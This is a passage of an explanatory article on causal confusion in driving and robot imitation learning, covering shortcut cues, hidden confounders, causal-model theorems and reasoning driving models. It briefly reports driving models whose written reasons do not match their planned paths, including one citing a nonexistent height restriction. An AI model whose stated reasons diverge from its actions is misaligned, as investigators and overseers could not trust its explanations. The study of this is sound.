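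In closed-loop tests, trial runs raised the Pong score to 11.6, close to the 12.3 of a comparable network that was never given the number. In Enduro, they recovered about half of the lost score. On two simpler tasks, a car that must climb a hill and a one-legged hopping robot, the method found the right causes within tens of runs. DAgger can also correct the shortcut, because the expert is asked about moments when the policy should have braked but did not. However, it needed tens of thousands of questions for the hopping robot. De Haan and colleagues' own method did not work on the Atari games when it relied on questions to the expert.

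The method assumes that a person or another network can divide the scene into separate factors. It also needs either an expert available to consult or a place where bad policies can fail safely, such as a game rather than a public road. De Haan and colleagues had not yet tried the method on realistic driving.

### Driving models that lean on their own speed

Engineers can easily mask a dashboard light, but it is harder to do without the car's speed and recent path, which many driving models receive as inputs and which reveal almost as much as the light does about the driver's last action. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that extrapolate from their own motion do very well in open-loop tests. In nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, 75% of the scenes show a car going straight, so predicting that the car will continue as before is usually right.

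Tang and colleagues measured this dependence in VAD-tiny, a small version of a network that detects road users, predicts their movements and plans a path up to three seconds ahead. On average, its planned path was 0.74 metres from the one the human driver took. When they set the car's speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.94 metres, and the share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.44% to 4.02%. Halving the speed input raised the error to 3.80 metres.

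Some of that increase is expected, because a car's speed affects where it will be in three seconds, so any planner that receives a false speed should plan worse. The test shows that the network depends heavily on the speed input, but it doesn't separate the shortcut from sensible use of speed. The supplement to *CausalVAD* also describes the baseline as having no inputs about the car's own state, which is hard to reconcile with a test that alters its speed input.

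The simplest remedy is to hide the cue at random during training, a technique called dropout, so the network cannot rely on it. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, dropout helped on the hill-climbing car, the hopping robot and UpNDown, but not on Pong or Enduro. Tang and colleagues object that dropout discards useful information about speed along with the misleading part.

CausalVAD tries to remove only the misleading part. It starts from backdoor adjustment, a formula for the effect of setting S on an outcome Y when a third factor Z influences both:

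P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) × P(z), summed over the values z of Z

The term do(S) stands for an intervention on S. An ordinary conditional probability weights each context z by how often it occurs with S, whereas this formula weights it by how often it occurs overall. Suppose that when the car ahead is braking, drivers slow 95% of the time at junctions and 60% elsewhere. Junctions make up 20% of all frames but 90% of the frames with a braking car ahead. Drivers then slow in 91.5% of the recorded frames with a braking car. The adjusted figure is 67%, because slowing due to the junction is no longer attributed to the braking car.

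A real driving network has no list of contexts to put into this formula. Tang and colleagues therefore ran a trained VAD over the recordings once and sorted its internal representations into ten clusters for objects, three for map features and six for the behaviour of other road users. They then trained a new network from scratch, with modules that estimate the part of each representation that the clusters can predict, then subtract some of that part. They call this an approximation of backdoor adjustment and do not claim to prove that it finds the true causes. The method relies on the assumptions that their causal graph of the network's stages is right and that the clusters match the contexts that mislead the network.

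In the open-loop test on nuScenes, CausalVAD had an average error of 0.54 metres and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with the baseline's 0.74 metres and 0.44%. When the speed input was set to zero, CausalVAD's error rose to 4.80 metres and the baseline's to 6.94. Both errors grew about ninefold, so the relative dependence on speed had hardly changed. CausalVAD had a clearer advantage when the speed input was set to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, where its error was 6.01 metres and the baseline's was 18.31.

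The 75% cut in open-loop collisions came with a more modest gain in closed loop, where the network has to drive. In the Bench2Drive simulator, which neither network had trained on, CausalVAD succeeded in 19.4% of attempts and VAD-tiny in 14.2%. With the speed input at zero, these rates fell to 4.5% and 2.3%. DriveMoE, a model optimised for closed-loop driving, reached 48.6% with normal inputs. Other developers have their models give reasons in words, but Tang and colleagues show one that slowed safely for a car cutting in and gave a nonexistent height restriction as the reason.

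### Learning from where the driver looks

A driver's gaze gives some indication of why they took the recorded actions. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze with an eye tracker while they drove in a simulator or played Atari games. They used the points where a person looked in nearby frames to make a mask of the important parts of the image. They then added a term to the cloning loss that penalises the network if its internal activity is concentrated outside the mask. The eye tracker is needed only during training.

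The method assumes that people look at what causes their actions and not at irrelevant things. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails because even experts get distracted. It plausibly holds for a number in the corner of an Atari screen, and in games with such a number their method outperformed plain cloning by 27.1% on average.

The driving experiments used 71 minutes of demonstrations from the CARLA simulator, covering ten tasks chosen as especially likely to produce causal confusion. Closed-loop tests gave each policy a score that combined progress along the route, collisions and other faults. Gaze training improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on unseen routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. The abstract's figure of 76% compares gaze training's gain with that of the next best method. The unseen routes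 are better evidence about changes in appearance than about new road rules or unfamiliar behaviour by other drivers.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues say explicitly that they did not design gaze training to address confusion over time, such as learning to repeat the last action. A mask can direct the network to the car ahead, but changes in that car's apparent size between frames also show whether the driver was already braking. The network could still use that information to repeat the driver's last action.

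### Hidden causes and unreliable sensors

Sometimes the true cause is missing from the recording. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert can observe from those that the expert cannot. A driver may feel ice that the cameras do not show and brake earlier because of it. A gust of wind that the driver did not notice would only add misleading patterns to the data. If the expert could observe the hidden factor, earlier events in the recording may help the learner infer it. The car's past motion gives rise to the braking shortcut, but it may also be the best available evidence of ice, so deleting it is not always safe.

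Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a learner that has only a noisy measurement of the hidden factor, such as wheel slip as a sign of grip. Cloning with this measurement fails when the sensor changes. Leaving the measurement out can also fail, because the link between the visible state and the hidden grip can change. Their method, CausIL, aims for the action that the expert would choose most often if someone set the visible state from outside, averaged over how common each level of grip is.

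To calculate this from recordings, CausIL needs the previous visible state and the noisy measurement to together provide enough information to tell the hidden factor's levels apart. The expert must also make decisions in the same way in the new environment, and each hidden level must remain about as common as before.

Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on real intensive-care records with a simulated expert who chose among three levels of treatment. In this open-loop test, which compared the policy's choices with the expert's, CausIL made fewer errors than cloning when the mix of patients or the measurement noise changed. However, its final policy acts on the visible state alone. A car with such a policy would brake the same way on ice and on dry asphalt whenever its speed and distances were the same, which is a bad trade-off if ice is rare but deadly.

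Another approach uses an instrumental variable, which affects the state that the expert responds to but is unrelated to the hidden factor. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a test for finding one in the data. They then train the policy either with a simulator or from recordings alone. The approach works only if the data contain such a variable.

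*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports closed-loop tests in simulated mazes. In one, the expert controls a four-legged robot and knows which way its body is facing, while the learner has only a compass to judge this. A hidden wind disturbs the compass and pushes the robot, so certain compass readings go with certain turns in the demonstrations. When the wind changes, a policy that learned this pattern steers the robot into walls. Given a causal diagram of the robot, the wind and the sensors, the paper's algorithm works out which inputs a policy can safely use and leaves out the compass.

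In the large version of this maze, the expert reached the goal 55.9% of the time. Plain cloning never reached it, while cloning without the compass succeeded 39.8% of the time. The best of the new methods reached 58.9%, slightly above the expert. In the hardest maze, where a humanoid robot had to cope with hidden tremors, the expert succeeded only 7.0% of the time, cloning with the unreliable sensor 5.0%, and cloning without it 8.0%. These differences are within the margin of error.

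Removing the false cause did not stop errors from compounding. Cloning without the compass reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the four-legged robot's medium maze and 71.2% in its large one. In a medium maze for the humanoid, where successful runs took more than 1,000 steps, cloning without the unreliable sensor reached only 30.8%. The new methods did better partly because they also practise in the maze, so, like DAgger, they need a place where a half-trained policy can make mistakes.

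As long as the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, policies with the compass did about as well as those without it, and sometimes better. The policies chose their own actions in these trials, so a closed-loop test does not necessarily expose a false cause; here it did so only when the wind changed. An engineer who did not know that wind disturbs the compass would have no particular reason to test for that effect, and could not have drawn the diagram that the algorithm needs.

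## When reliable adaptation requires a causal model

The algorithm that steered the four-legged robot through its maze needed a person to draw it a causal diagram. Most developers of cars and robots instead train a large network on plenty of data, and the network might find regularities that carry over to new places without representing causes. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent that performs close to the optimum under a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design and training.

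This theorem holds even though, in experiments, predictors restricted to causes did worse in new environments than predictors that used all available variables. The results seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of shift and different uses of causal knowledge.

### The decision task

The theorem is about a single decision. The environment is a set of variables, such as weather, cones and lane closures, that influence each other according to some causal model. The agent observes some or none of these variables and chooses an action. A utility function then assigns the outcome a number based on the action and some of the variables.

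A shift, written σ, is an intervention on the environment. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule might fix the variable at one value, add two to it, or swap yes and no. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Shifts can also hide some of the agent's inputs.

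The agent's regret in an environment is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy there. The theorem requires the regret to stay below some number δ under every shift:

E[U | π, σ] ≥ E[U | π*, σ] − δ, for all σ

Here π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that shift. If δ is zero, the agent's choices under all the shifts determine the causal graph and its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility directly or indirectly. If δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

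### How a switch reveals a probability

The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's choices, by finding the shift at which its best action changes. Take a car that must either stay in its lane or leave it. Staying in an open lane pays 1, staying in a closed lane pays −9, and leaving pays 0. If the lane is closed with probability p, the expected payoff of staying is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p,

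so staying is best as long as p is below 0.1.

Suppose that in this town only cones close a lane, and they do so with probability r, because they sometimes leave enough room to pass. The car cannot see the cones, but it knows the probability q that someone has placed them. The probability of a closure is then q × r.

An observer who does not know r can vary q and watch the car, which stays when q is low and leaves when q is high. If the car always makes the best choice and switches at q = 0.125, then 0.125 × r = 0.1, so r = 0.8. The observer has learned how often cones mean a closure without seeing any cones or closed lanes.

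Richens and Everitt's general formula gives the same answer. It mixes two interventions that call for different actions, and the switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − A/B),

where A is the advantage of staying over leaving under the intervention with weight q, and B is the same advantage under the other. The first intervention here places the cones, so A = 1 − 10r. The second removes them and opens the lane, so B = 1. The formula reduces to q = 1/(10r), which is 0.125 when r is 0.8.

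The same method shows the direction of causation. In this town, a lane is closed 80% of the time with cones in place and never without them. In another town, crews close 5% of lanes and put out the cones afterwards. Adding or removing cones there leaves the chance of a closure at 5%, so staying is the best policy at every value of q. To measure that 5%, the observer has to mix in an intervention that closes the lane outright. The car will switch when these closures make up about 5.3% of cases, with or without cones. Since the cones do not change the switching point, they do not cause the closure.

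With more variables, the proof starts from those that affect the utility directly and works backwards to their causes, then to the causes of those causes.

Real agents make mistakes, so their switching point is less precise. If the car may lose up to 0.1 in expected payoff, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.1125 and q = 0.1375, and an observer who assumed the switch was optimal would estimate r as somewhere between 0.73 and 0.89. In simulations with two hidden variables and 1,000 random environments, Richens and Everitt found that the agent's choices still revealed the correct causal structure about 90% of the time when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions.

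A looser bound on regret can make causal knowledge unnecessary. A car that always leaves the lane never loses more than 1 compared with the best policy, and an observer could learn nothing about cones from its behaviour. If a regret of 1 is acceptable, this car is robust without any causal model. Much cautious engineering accepts a known loss to avoid having to understand the situation. The theorem applies to systems that have to be both safe and nearly as useful as possible.

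### What the theorem assumes

The agent is assumed to know which shift has occurred, as the car knew q. Without this information its task would be harder and would still require the same knowledge. The assumption matters in practice because a causal model alone would not be enough for a car that neither sees the cones nor knows q. Such a car cannot have small regret, because staying is right when q is 0 and leaving is right when q is 1. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a way to plan without being told the shift. The agent keeps probabilities over which environment it is in and over the state of that environment, and updates both as it observes more.

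The best policy must also depend on the environment. If one action were best everywhere, an agent could be robust by always taking it. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change an outcome's spread but not its average. If only the average affects the utility, the agent's choices cannot reveal that variable's influence.

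The most demanding assumption is that the agent can cope with every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including variables it never observes. No car will encounter all of these shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. They do not work out how much a realistic set would require.

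### Actions that change the environment

The original theorem also requires that the agent's action does not influence the environment variables that affect its utility. A program that labels X-rays can meet this condition, but most driving and robotics tasks do not, because a car that changes lanes affects the traffic around it and a robot that picks up a tool changes its surroundings.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that robust agents must have learned a causal model in these settings too. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), describes an algorithm that again relies on switching points. In its worked example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a hidden variable that is either 0 or 1.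 One intervention makes the variable 0 with an unknown probability, and a second sets it to 1. When the two are mixed, the agent switches its guess at the point where the first has a weight of 5/7. At that point 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the unknown probability is 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper needs to know the direct effects of the agent's action in advance. For a robot, that means knowing which variables its gripper changes and with what probabilities, which is a large part of what a roboticist would hope to learn. The algorithm also assumes that the agent always chooses optimally. Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on agents with small regret when they presented it.

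They also show that one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model of an environment with other agents, provided those agents follow fixed policies. A fixed policy can respond to what happens on the road, so the result covers a driver who brakes when a car cuts in, but not drivers who gradually learn that driverless cars always give way and start to exploit it.

Mechanisms that change over time cause a similar difficulty. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm where irrigation normally makes the soil wetter but has a negligible effect in the rainy season, because the soil is already saturated. A model recovered from two rainy days would omit the link between irrigation and moisture, so it would be wrong in summer.

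*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. It proves that an agent which succeeds at long sequences of subgoals must have learned to predict what each action leads to. An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned this. Adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. To reach any address in its own city, a car may need to know that cones and closures go together, but not which causes the other. If somebody starts moving the cones, the car also needs to know the direction of causation.

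### Predicting from causes alone

An older and simpler proposal is to find the features that cause the outcome and ignore the rest. It assumes that the same mechanism produces the outcome in every environment. If so, the relation between the outcome and its direct causes stays the same, however much the causes themselves change. The outcome's relations with other features may change.

Invariant prediction uses this idea in reverse. An analyst collects data from several environments, searches for sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, and predicts from one of those sets. In 2016 Peters and colleagues introduced a version called invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features that appear in every such set. Under suitable conditions, all of these features are causes of the outcome.

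Predicting from an outcome's direct causes gives the smallest possible maximum error if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large and the mechanism behind the outcome does not change. But a predictor with the smallest maximum error can do poorly when the interventions are mild.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) illustrate the trade-off with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. Both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t between the old population and the new one, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. The table gives the average squared error in the new population of three predictors trained on the old one, calculated from their formulas.

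| Size of shift t | Two causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

Predicting from all the variables is best until t reaches about 1.2. It still beats predicting from the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4, and beyond that its error grows without limit. Predicting from the causes alone is never the best choice in this example, because the stable symptom provides useful information however large the shift is.

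Invariant causal prediction can do even worse. If the data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause, the method returns that cause alone. A predictor that uses only this cause will fail in the new population, where the second cause has also shifted. Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the method often returns no features.

### Sixteen tests on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the proposal on 16 prediction tasks with data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had a natural division into environments. The diabetes data, for example, was divided by race.

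Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features into a strict group of almost certain causes of the outcome and a wider group of arguable causes. For diabetes, the strict group was education, former smoking, sex and marital status, and the wider group included obesity and diet. They put high blood pressure and heart disease in a group of effects, since diabetes raises the risk of both. They then trained some 42,000 models on the different groups and compared their accuracy in familiar and new environments.

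Models that used all the features had the best accuracy in new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models using the wider group of causes did better than those using only the strict group. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new environments was no smaller for the causal models, with one apparent exception. In the hospital mortality task, the models with only strict causes lost less accuracy because they predicted the more common outcome for everybody. In the five tasks with features that were clearly effects, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new environments.

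Methods for learning invariant relations did not beat ordinary models trained on the wider group of causes in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could compare them. Invariant causal prediction found causes in one of the six tasks where they tried it. Another causal discovery algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is much more plausibly a result.

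Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may have sorted some features wrongly and that the data may lack important causes. To test how much the sorting mattered, they removed single features from the strict group, added single features to the wider one, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these feature sets did better than using all the features. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments. That skill is surely a cause of the answer, so the exceptions don't support the causal proposal.

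### Why both results hold

The theorem requires low regret under every local intervention, however extreme. The environments Nastl and Hardt studied differed in the ways that groups of people ordinarily do. Nastl and Hardt suggest that some may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. In that case, the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in every environment, and a model with more information about the person will predict better. This is the same covariate shift as in the city with more wet junctions, and it gives no reason to discard a useful feature. It corresponds to the top rows of the table in Kostin and colleagues' example. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

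The other difference is that a causal model describes the effects of the outcome as well as its causes, and how reliable each effect is as evidence. A doctor with a good causal model of diabetes would take high blood pressure into account, and would give a normal reading less weight if the patient had started taking blood pressure tablets. A predictor restricted to the causes of diabetes cannot do either.

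Likewise, when crews put out cones after closing a lane, the cones are an effect of the closure. A car with the full causal model would use them, while a car restricted to causes would ignore the best evidence on the road. In the skin cancer example, an analyst who had the full model and knew what had shifted would choose the middle column of the table, which has half the error of using the causes alone. Nastl and Hardt's predictors had no information about what had changed between environments.

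Their study therefore does not contradict the theorem or, as they note, the theory behind invariant prediction, whose assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. But it is strong evidence against training on causes alone as a general method. They put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where these methods succeed, and name two promising candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system, which alters how the data are generated and not just which patients arrive.

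Driving involves both types of shift. More rain changes how often a car meets familiar situations, and in that case it is sensible to use every feature. Closing a lane but leaving its old markings visible changes what those markings mean, and a causal model should help most with this type of shift.

### Newer tests

Kostin and colleagues prove that an analyst needs roughly 1/Δ labelled examples from the new environment to choose between a causal predictor and an ordinary one, where Δ is the difference between the two predictors' errors, and that no algorithm can reliably do better. In their skin cancer example, Δ is about 0.83 when the shift is 3, so a handful of examples would be enough. When the shift is 1.2, Δ is less than 0.01 and the analyst would need well over a hundred, although the wrong choice would then add less than 0.01 to the error. Partial causal knowledge is therefore most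 useful when the shift is large and new data are scarce.

Experiments with agents have had mixed results. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports that adding explicit causal structure to networks that predict the results of actions improved generalisation. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) makes a more careful comparison between models trained on matched data with and without a causal graph. When the models could observe everything, the graph had no direct effect on their errors in new conditions. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment and when the layout changed, but made little difference when the other agents changed their policies, which suggests that this kind of causal graph does not solve partner shift.

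An inaccurate causal model can also do harm. *CausalNav* (2026) describes a controller that plans with a causal model only if the model passes a reliability check, and otherwise falls back on a simpler expert. In a standard pendulum task, the model failed the check in every run. A version forced to use the model scored 34 to 54 points lower than the fallback.

### Learning the model, and telling whether a system has one

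The theorem gives no method for learning a causal model, but it implies that some training data can never be enough, such as recordings from one environment that fit both the claim that closures cause cones and the claim that cones cause closures. Unlabelled data from a second environment can help. If crews there close more lanes and cones become more common, this is evidence that closures cause cones.

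Agents can also experiment. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes an agent that chooses its own interventions out of curiosity to learn a causal graph that changes with the situation, and reports that the agent generalised to new situations in a robot-arm task. A car on a public road has far less freedom to experiment than a robot arm pushing blocks.

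Training on many tasks may produce a suitable model even when developers don't explicitly train for one. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove in *When do neural networks learn world models?* that networks trained on several tasks can recover the hidden variables behind their data, if the networks favour simple functions in a particular mathematical sense. But the result is sensitive to the network's architecture, so developers cannot assume it will hold.

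Finding out whether a given system has a causal model is also hard. The proofs show how to recover one from the agent's choices under an enormous number of interventions, including interventions on hidden variables. The running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables. With only 20 yes-or-no variables, one term in the running time exceeds a trillion. Asking a driving model causal questions takes much less work, but correct verbal answers do not show that its steering depends on them.

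Success in a few new cities does not establish that a car has the full causal model, because the theorem's conclusion follows only from success under the whole set of shifts. A system may also have the model without using it to plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues stress that their proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's policy, which could be a table listing the right action for every shift.

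Failure is also ambiguous evidence of whether an agent has a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still act badly because of errors in planning. The Waymo that detected deep water and drove into it, for example, could have had a good model of what floods do to cars.

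## Driving models that state a reason before they act

Some developers now train driving models to write a reason before planning a path, for example that the car should move left because a stopped lorry blocks the right side of its lane. They hope this will make cars more reliable in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned to connect blocked lanes with moving over might also move over for an obstacle it has never encountered. Engineers and accident investigators could read the reasons to learn why a car acted as it did.

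However, a model could plan the path directly from the camera images and separately write a plausible reason that had no influence on the path. An investigator would learn little from such a reason.

### How Alpamayo-R1 works

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of these models, a vision-language-action model of the same name from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's experiments, the model received two seconds of images from two forward-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and, in some tests, its route. It then wrote a short reason and planned the car's path for about the next six seconds.

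Teaching a model to give reasons requires examples. NVIDIA's researchers found that many existing examples were vague or included things that had not affected the decision, such as sunny weather. Some included events that happened after the decision, because the labeller had watched the whole clip.

The alternative, called the Chain of Causation, separates what the driver could have seen from what the driver then did. Suppose a driver slows down behind a stopped lorry. The labeller first watches only the two seconds that end half a second before the car slows, and lists whatever might affect the driver's decision. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven ways to adjust speed and eight ways to steer. The finished label explains the decision using only the things already listed, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.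 People label roughly a tenth of the examples, and AI models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure. The dataset contains 700,000 clips.

This procedure keeps later events out of the reasons, but a label is only the labeller's opinion of what caused the decision. Nobody asked the driver, or removed the lorry to see whether the car would still have slowed. The labels reflect what people and language models already know about the causes of driving decisions, so they should work well at a red light and less well in a scene that puzzles the labeller.

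NVIDIA then fine-tuned the model on these labels. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to the labelled reason r and the recorded path a, given the observations o. Because the reason comes first, the logarithm of this probability splits into two terms:

log π(r, a | o) = log π(r | o) + log π(a | o, r)

The path in the last term can depend on the reason, but also directly on the images and the car's motion. If the images and motion already predict the path well, fine-tuning does little to make the model use the reason. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning does not guarantee that the reason and the path agree. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never continued.

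To improve agreement, they added reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same situation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A separate AI model grades each reason from 0 to 5 for how well it matches the label. A simple program awards 1 if the speed changes and steering in the path match those described in the reason, and 0 otherwise. Further rewards favour paths that stay close to the human driver's, avoid collisions and are smooth. The table shows the results for a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

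| Training | Grade for reason | Reason and path agree | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reason and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasons alone made them much better but made their agreement with the planned path worse, so a good explanation is no evidence that the car will do what it describes. The agreement reward corrected this. But the model earns the same reward whether the path follows from the reason or the reason only describes a path the model would have planned anyway.

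The last component is the trajectory decoder. During training, the model also writes the path as a series of 128 tokens, which allows reinforcement learning to adjust the reason and the path together. Writing out these tokens on the road would be too slow, so a separate network produces the path there by a method called flow matching. It starts with random values x for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, and improves them in small steps:

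x(t + δ) = x(t) + δ × v(x(t), o, r)

Here v is a correction the network has learned to calculate, and δ is 0.1 or 0.2, so there are ten or five steps. Equations of motion turn the final values into positions, so a car can physically follow the path. Like the fine-tuned model, the decoder has access to both the reason and the observations, and nothing in its design forces it to rely on the reason.

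Decoding the path in five steps takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for writing it as tokens. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason. A version without reasons takes 29.

### What NVIDIA gained

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model that it had fine-tuned on the same clips to plan paths without giving reasons. It tested both models in regions that it had kept out of the training data. Giving reasons lowered the loss in these new regions, but the tests didn't measure the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar regions.

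In the open-loop test, each model proposed six paths, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the closest one and the human driver's path over six seconds. In difficult situations, adding reasons reduced this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which is the headline 12% improvement. In a broader set of situations, the error fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, or 4.8%. The measure is generous because a car can follow only one of the six paths.

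NVIDIA also tested a model that gave short labels to its intended movements, such as "steer left", but no reason. Its error in the difficult situations was 0.928 metres. About half of the improvement therefore came from naming the movements, and the rest from adding the reason.

In closed loop, the models drove through 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area in 11% of them (about 8 scenes) and the model without reasons in 17% (about 13), a reduction of 35%. Both percentages have a margin of error of two or three points. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters from behind, the average distance between incidents was practically the same for both models, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

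The other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the results are better evidence of how well the car stays on an unfamiliar road than of how well it deals with unfamiliar people, who would react. NVIDIA's test car also drove through city streets without human intervention, but *Alpamayo-R1* presents this as a demonstration and gives no comparison or error rate for the drive.

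NVIDIA has released several newer versions, including Alpamayo-1.5 in 2026 and, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026. Alpamayo 2 Super builds on a newer vision-language model, and its licence lets companies adapt it and use it commercially. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about making such models small and fast enough for a car's onboard computer, and features a version called Alpamayo 2 Edge. On 3 December NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation. Outside researchers have published tests of Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5, but their findings may not hold for later versions.

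### Reasons for driving through roadworks

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to handle closed lanes, so roadworks are an obvious place to test whether having a model write out its reasons helps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorkDrive* that general vision-language models can detect cones and barriers but fail to connect them with the right driving decision. When asked to explain a decision, the models tend to cite things common in their training data, such as traffic lights and pedestrians.

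Jiang and colleagues therefore give the labelling model a list of facts about each scene. One program finds objects in the image, using 45 categories for roadworks and 11 for ordinary traffic. Other programs estimate how far away each object is, trace its outline and follow it from frame to frame. The list gives each object's type, horizontal position and rough distance, and separates objects on the car's path from those further to the side.

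The labelling model, either GPT-5.2 or an open model from the Qwen family, first chooses the driver's decision using later images. It then identifies the causes from the current and earlier images, and combines cause and decision into a sentence. GPT-5.2 checks the result and rejects labels that score below 8 out of 10. The list of facts is used only for labelling. The finished driving model receives three images and the car's recent path, and has to find the cones itself.

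Hindsight can still affect these labels. The program decides which objects are on the car's path by drawing a corridor around the route the driver went on to take. The labelling model receives this information when it identifies causes, even though it is not given the later images at that stage. The corridor can also leave out the cause of a move. If a driver moves right to avoid barriers on the left, the barriers may lie outside the corridor and count as peripheral.

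Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 801 clips of roadworks and tested it on 110 others. They measured path errors in pixels because the dataset marks the driver's route on the image rather than on a map.

| What the model writes | Average path error | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 pixels | 14.66% |
| Reason, then path | 11.87 pixels | 12.34% |
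| Reason, steering action, then path | 11.01 pixels | 11.49% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 10.68 pixels | 7.03% |

The reason and the steering action together reduced the path error by 9.0%. The steering action, one of five options such as "steer left" or "go straight", accounts for almost four fifths of this reduction. No version states an action without a reason, so it is unclear whether the reason contributes to that larger share. Adding the list of facts to the labelling process helped a little. Without it, the version with a reason and an action had an error of 11.37 pixels.

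Reinforcement learning then reduced the error by a further 3.0%. Apart from a format check, the only reward was for agreement between the stated steering action and the curve of the path. As expected, agreement rose, from 80.2% to 100%. The falls in path error and predicted collisions are more interesting, because the training did not directly reward either.

These results are all open-loop, so a "collision" means that a predicted path overlapped an obstacle in a recording. WorkDrive's paths never controlled a car, even in simulation, so it is unknown whether small errors would compound and put a car on the wrong side of a row of cones. The test clips show new construction sites but come from the same cities as the training clips, so performance in new cities is untested.

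### Driving without reasons or images

Even a real improvement in driving does not establish that the written reason steers the car. There are two main possibilities:

scene → reason → path

reason ← scene → path

On the first graph, the path depends on the reason. On the second, the model works out both from the scene, and they agree because they have a common cause. As with the cones and the closed lane, telling the two graphs apart takes an intervention, in this case changing the reason while keeping the scene the same. (A model may also combine the two, with the scene influencing the path both directly and through the reason.)

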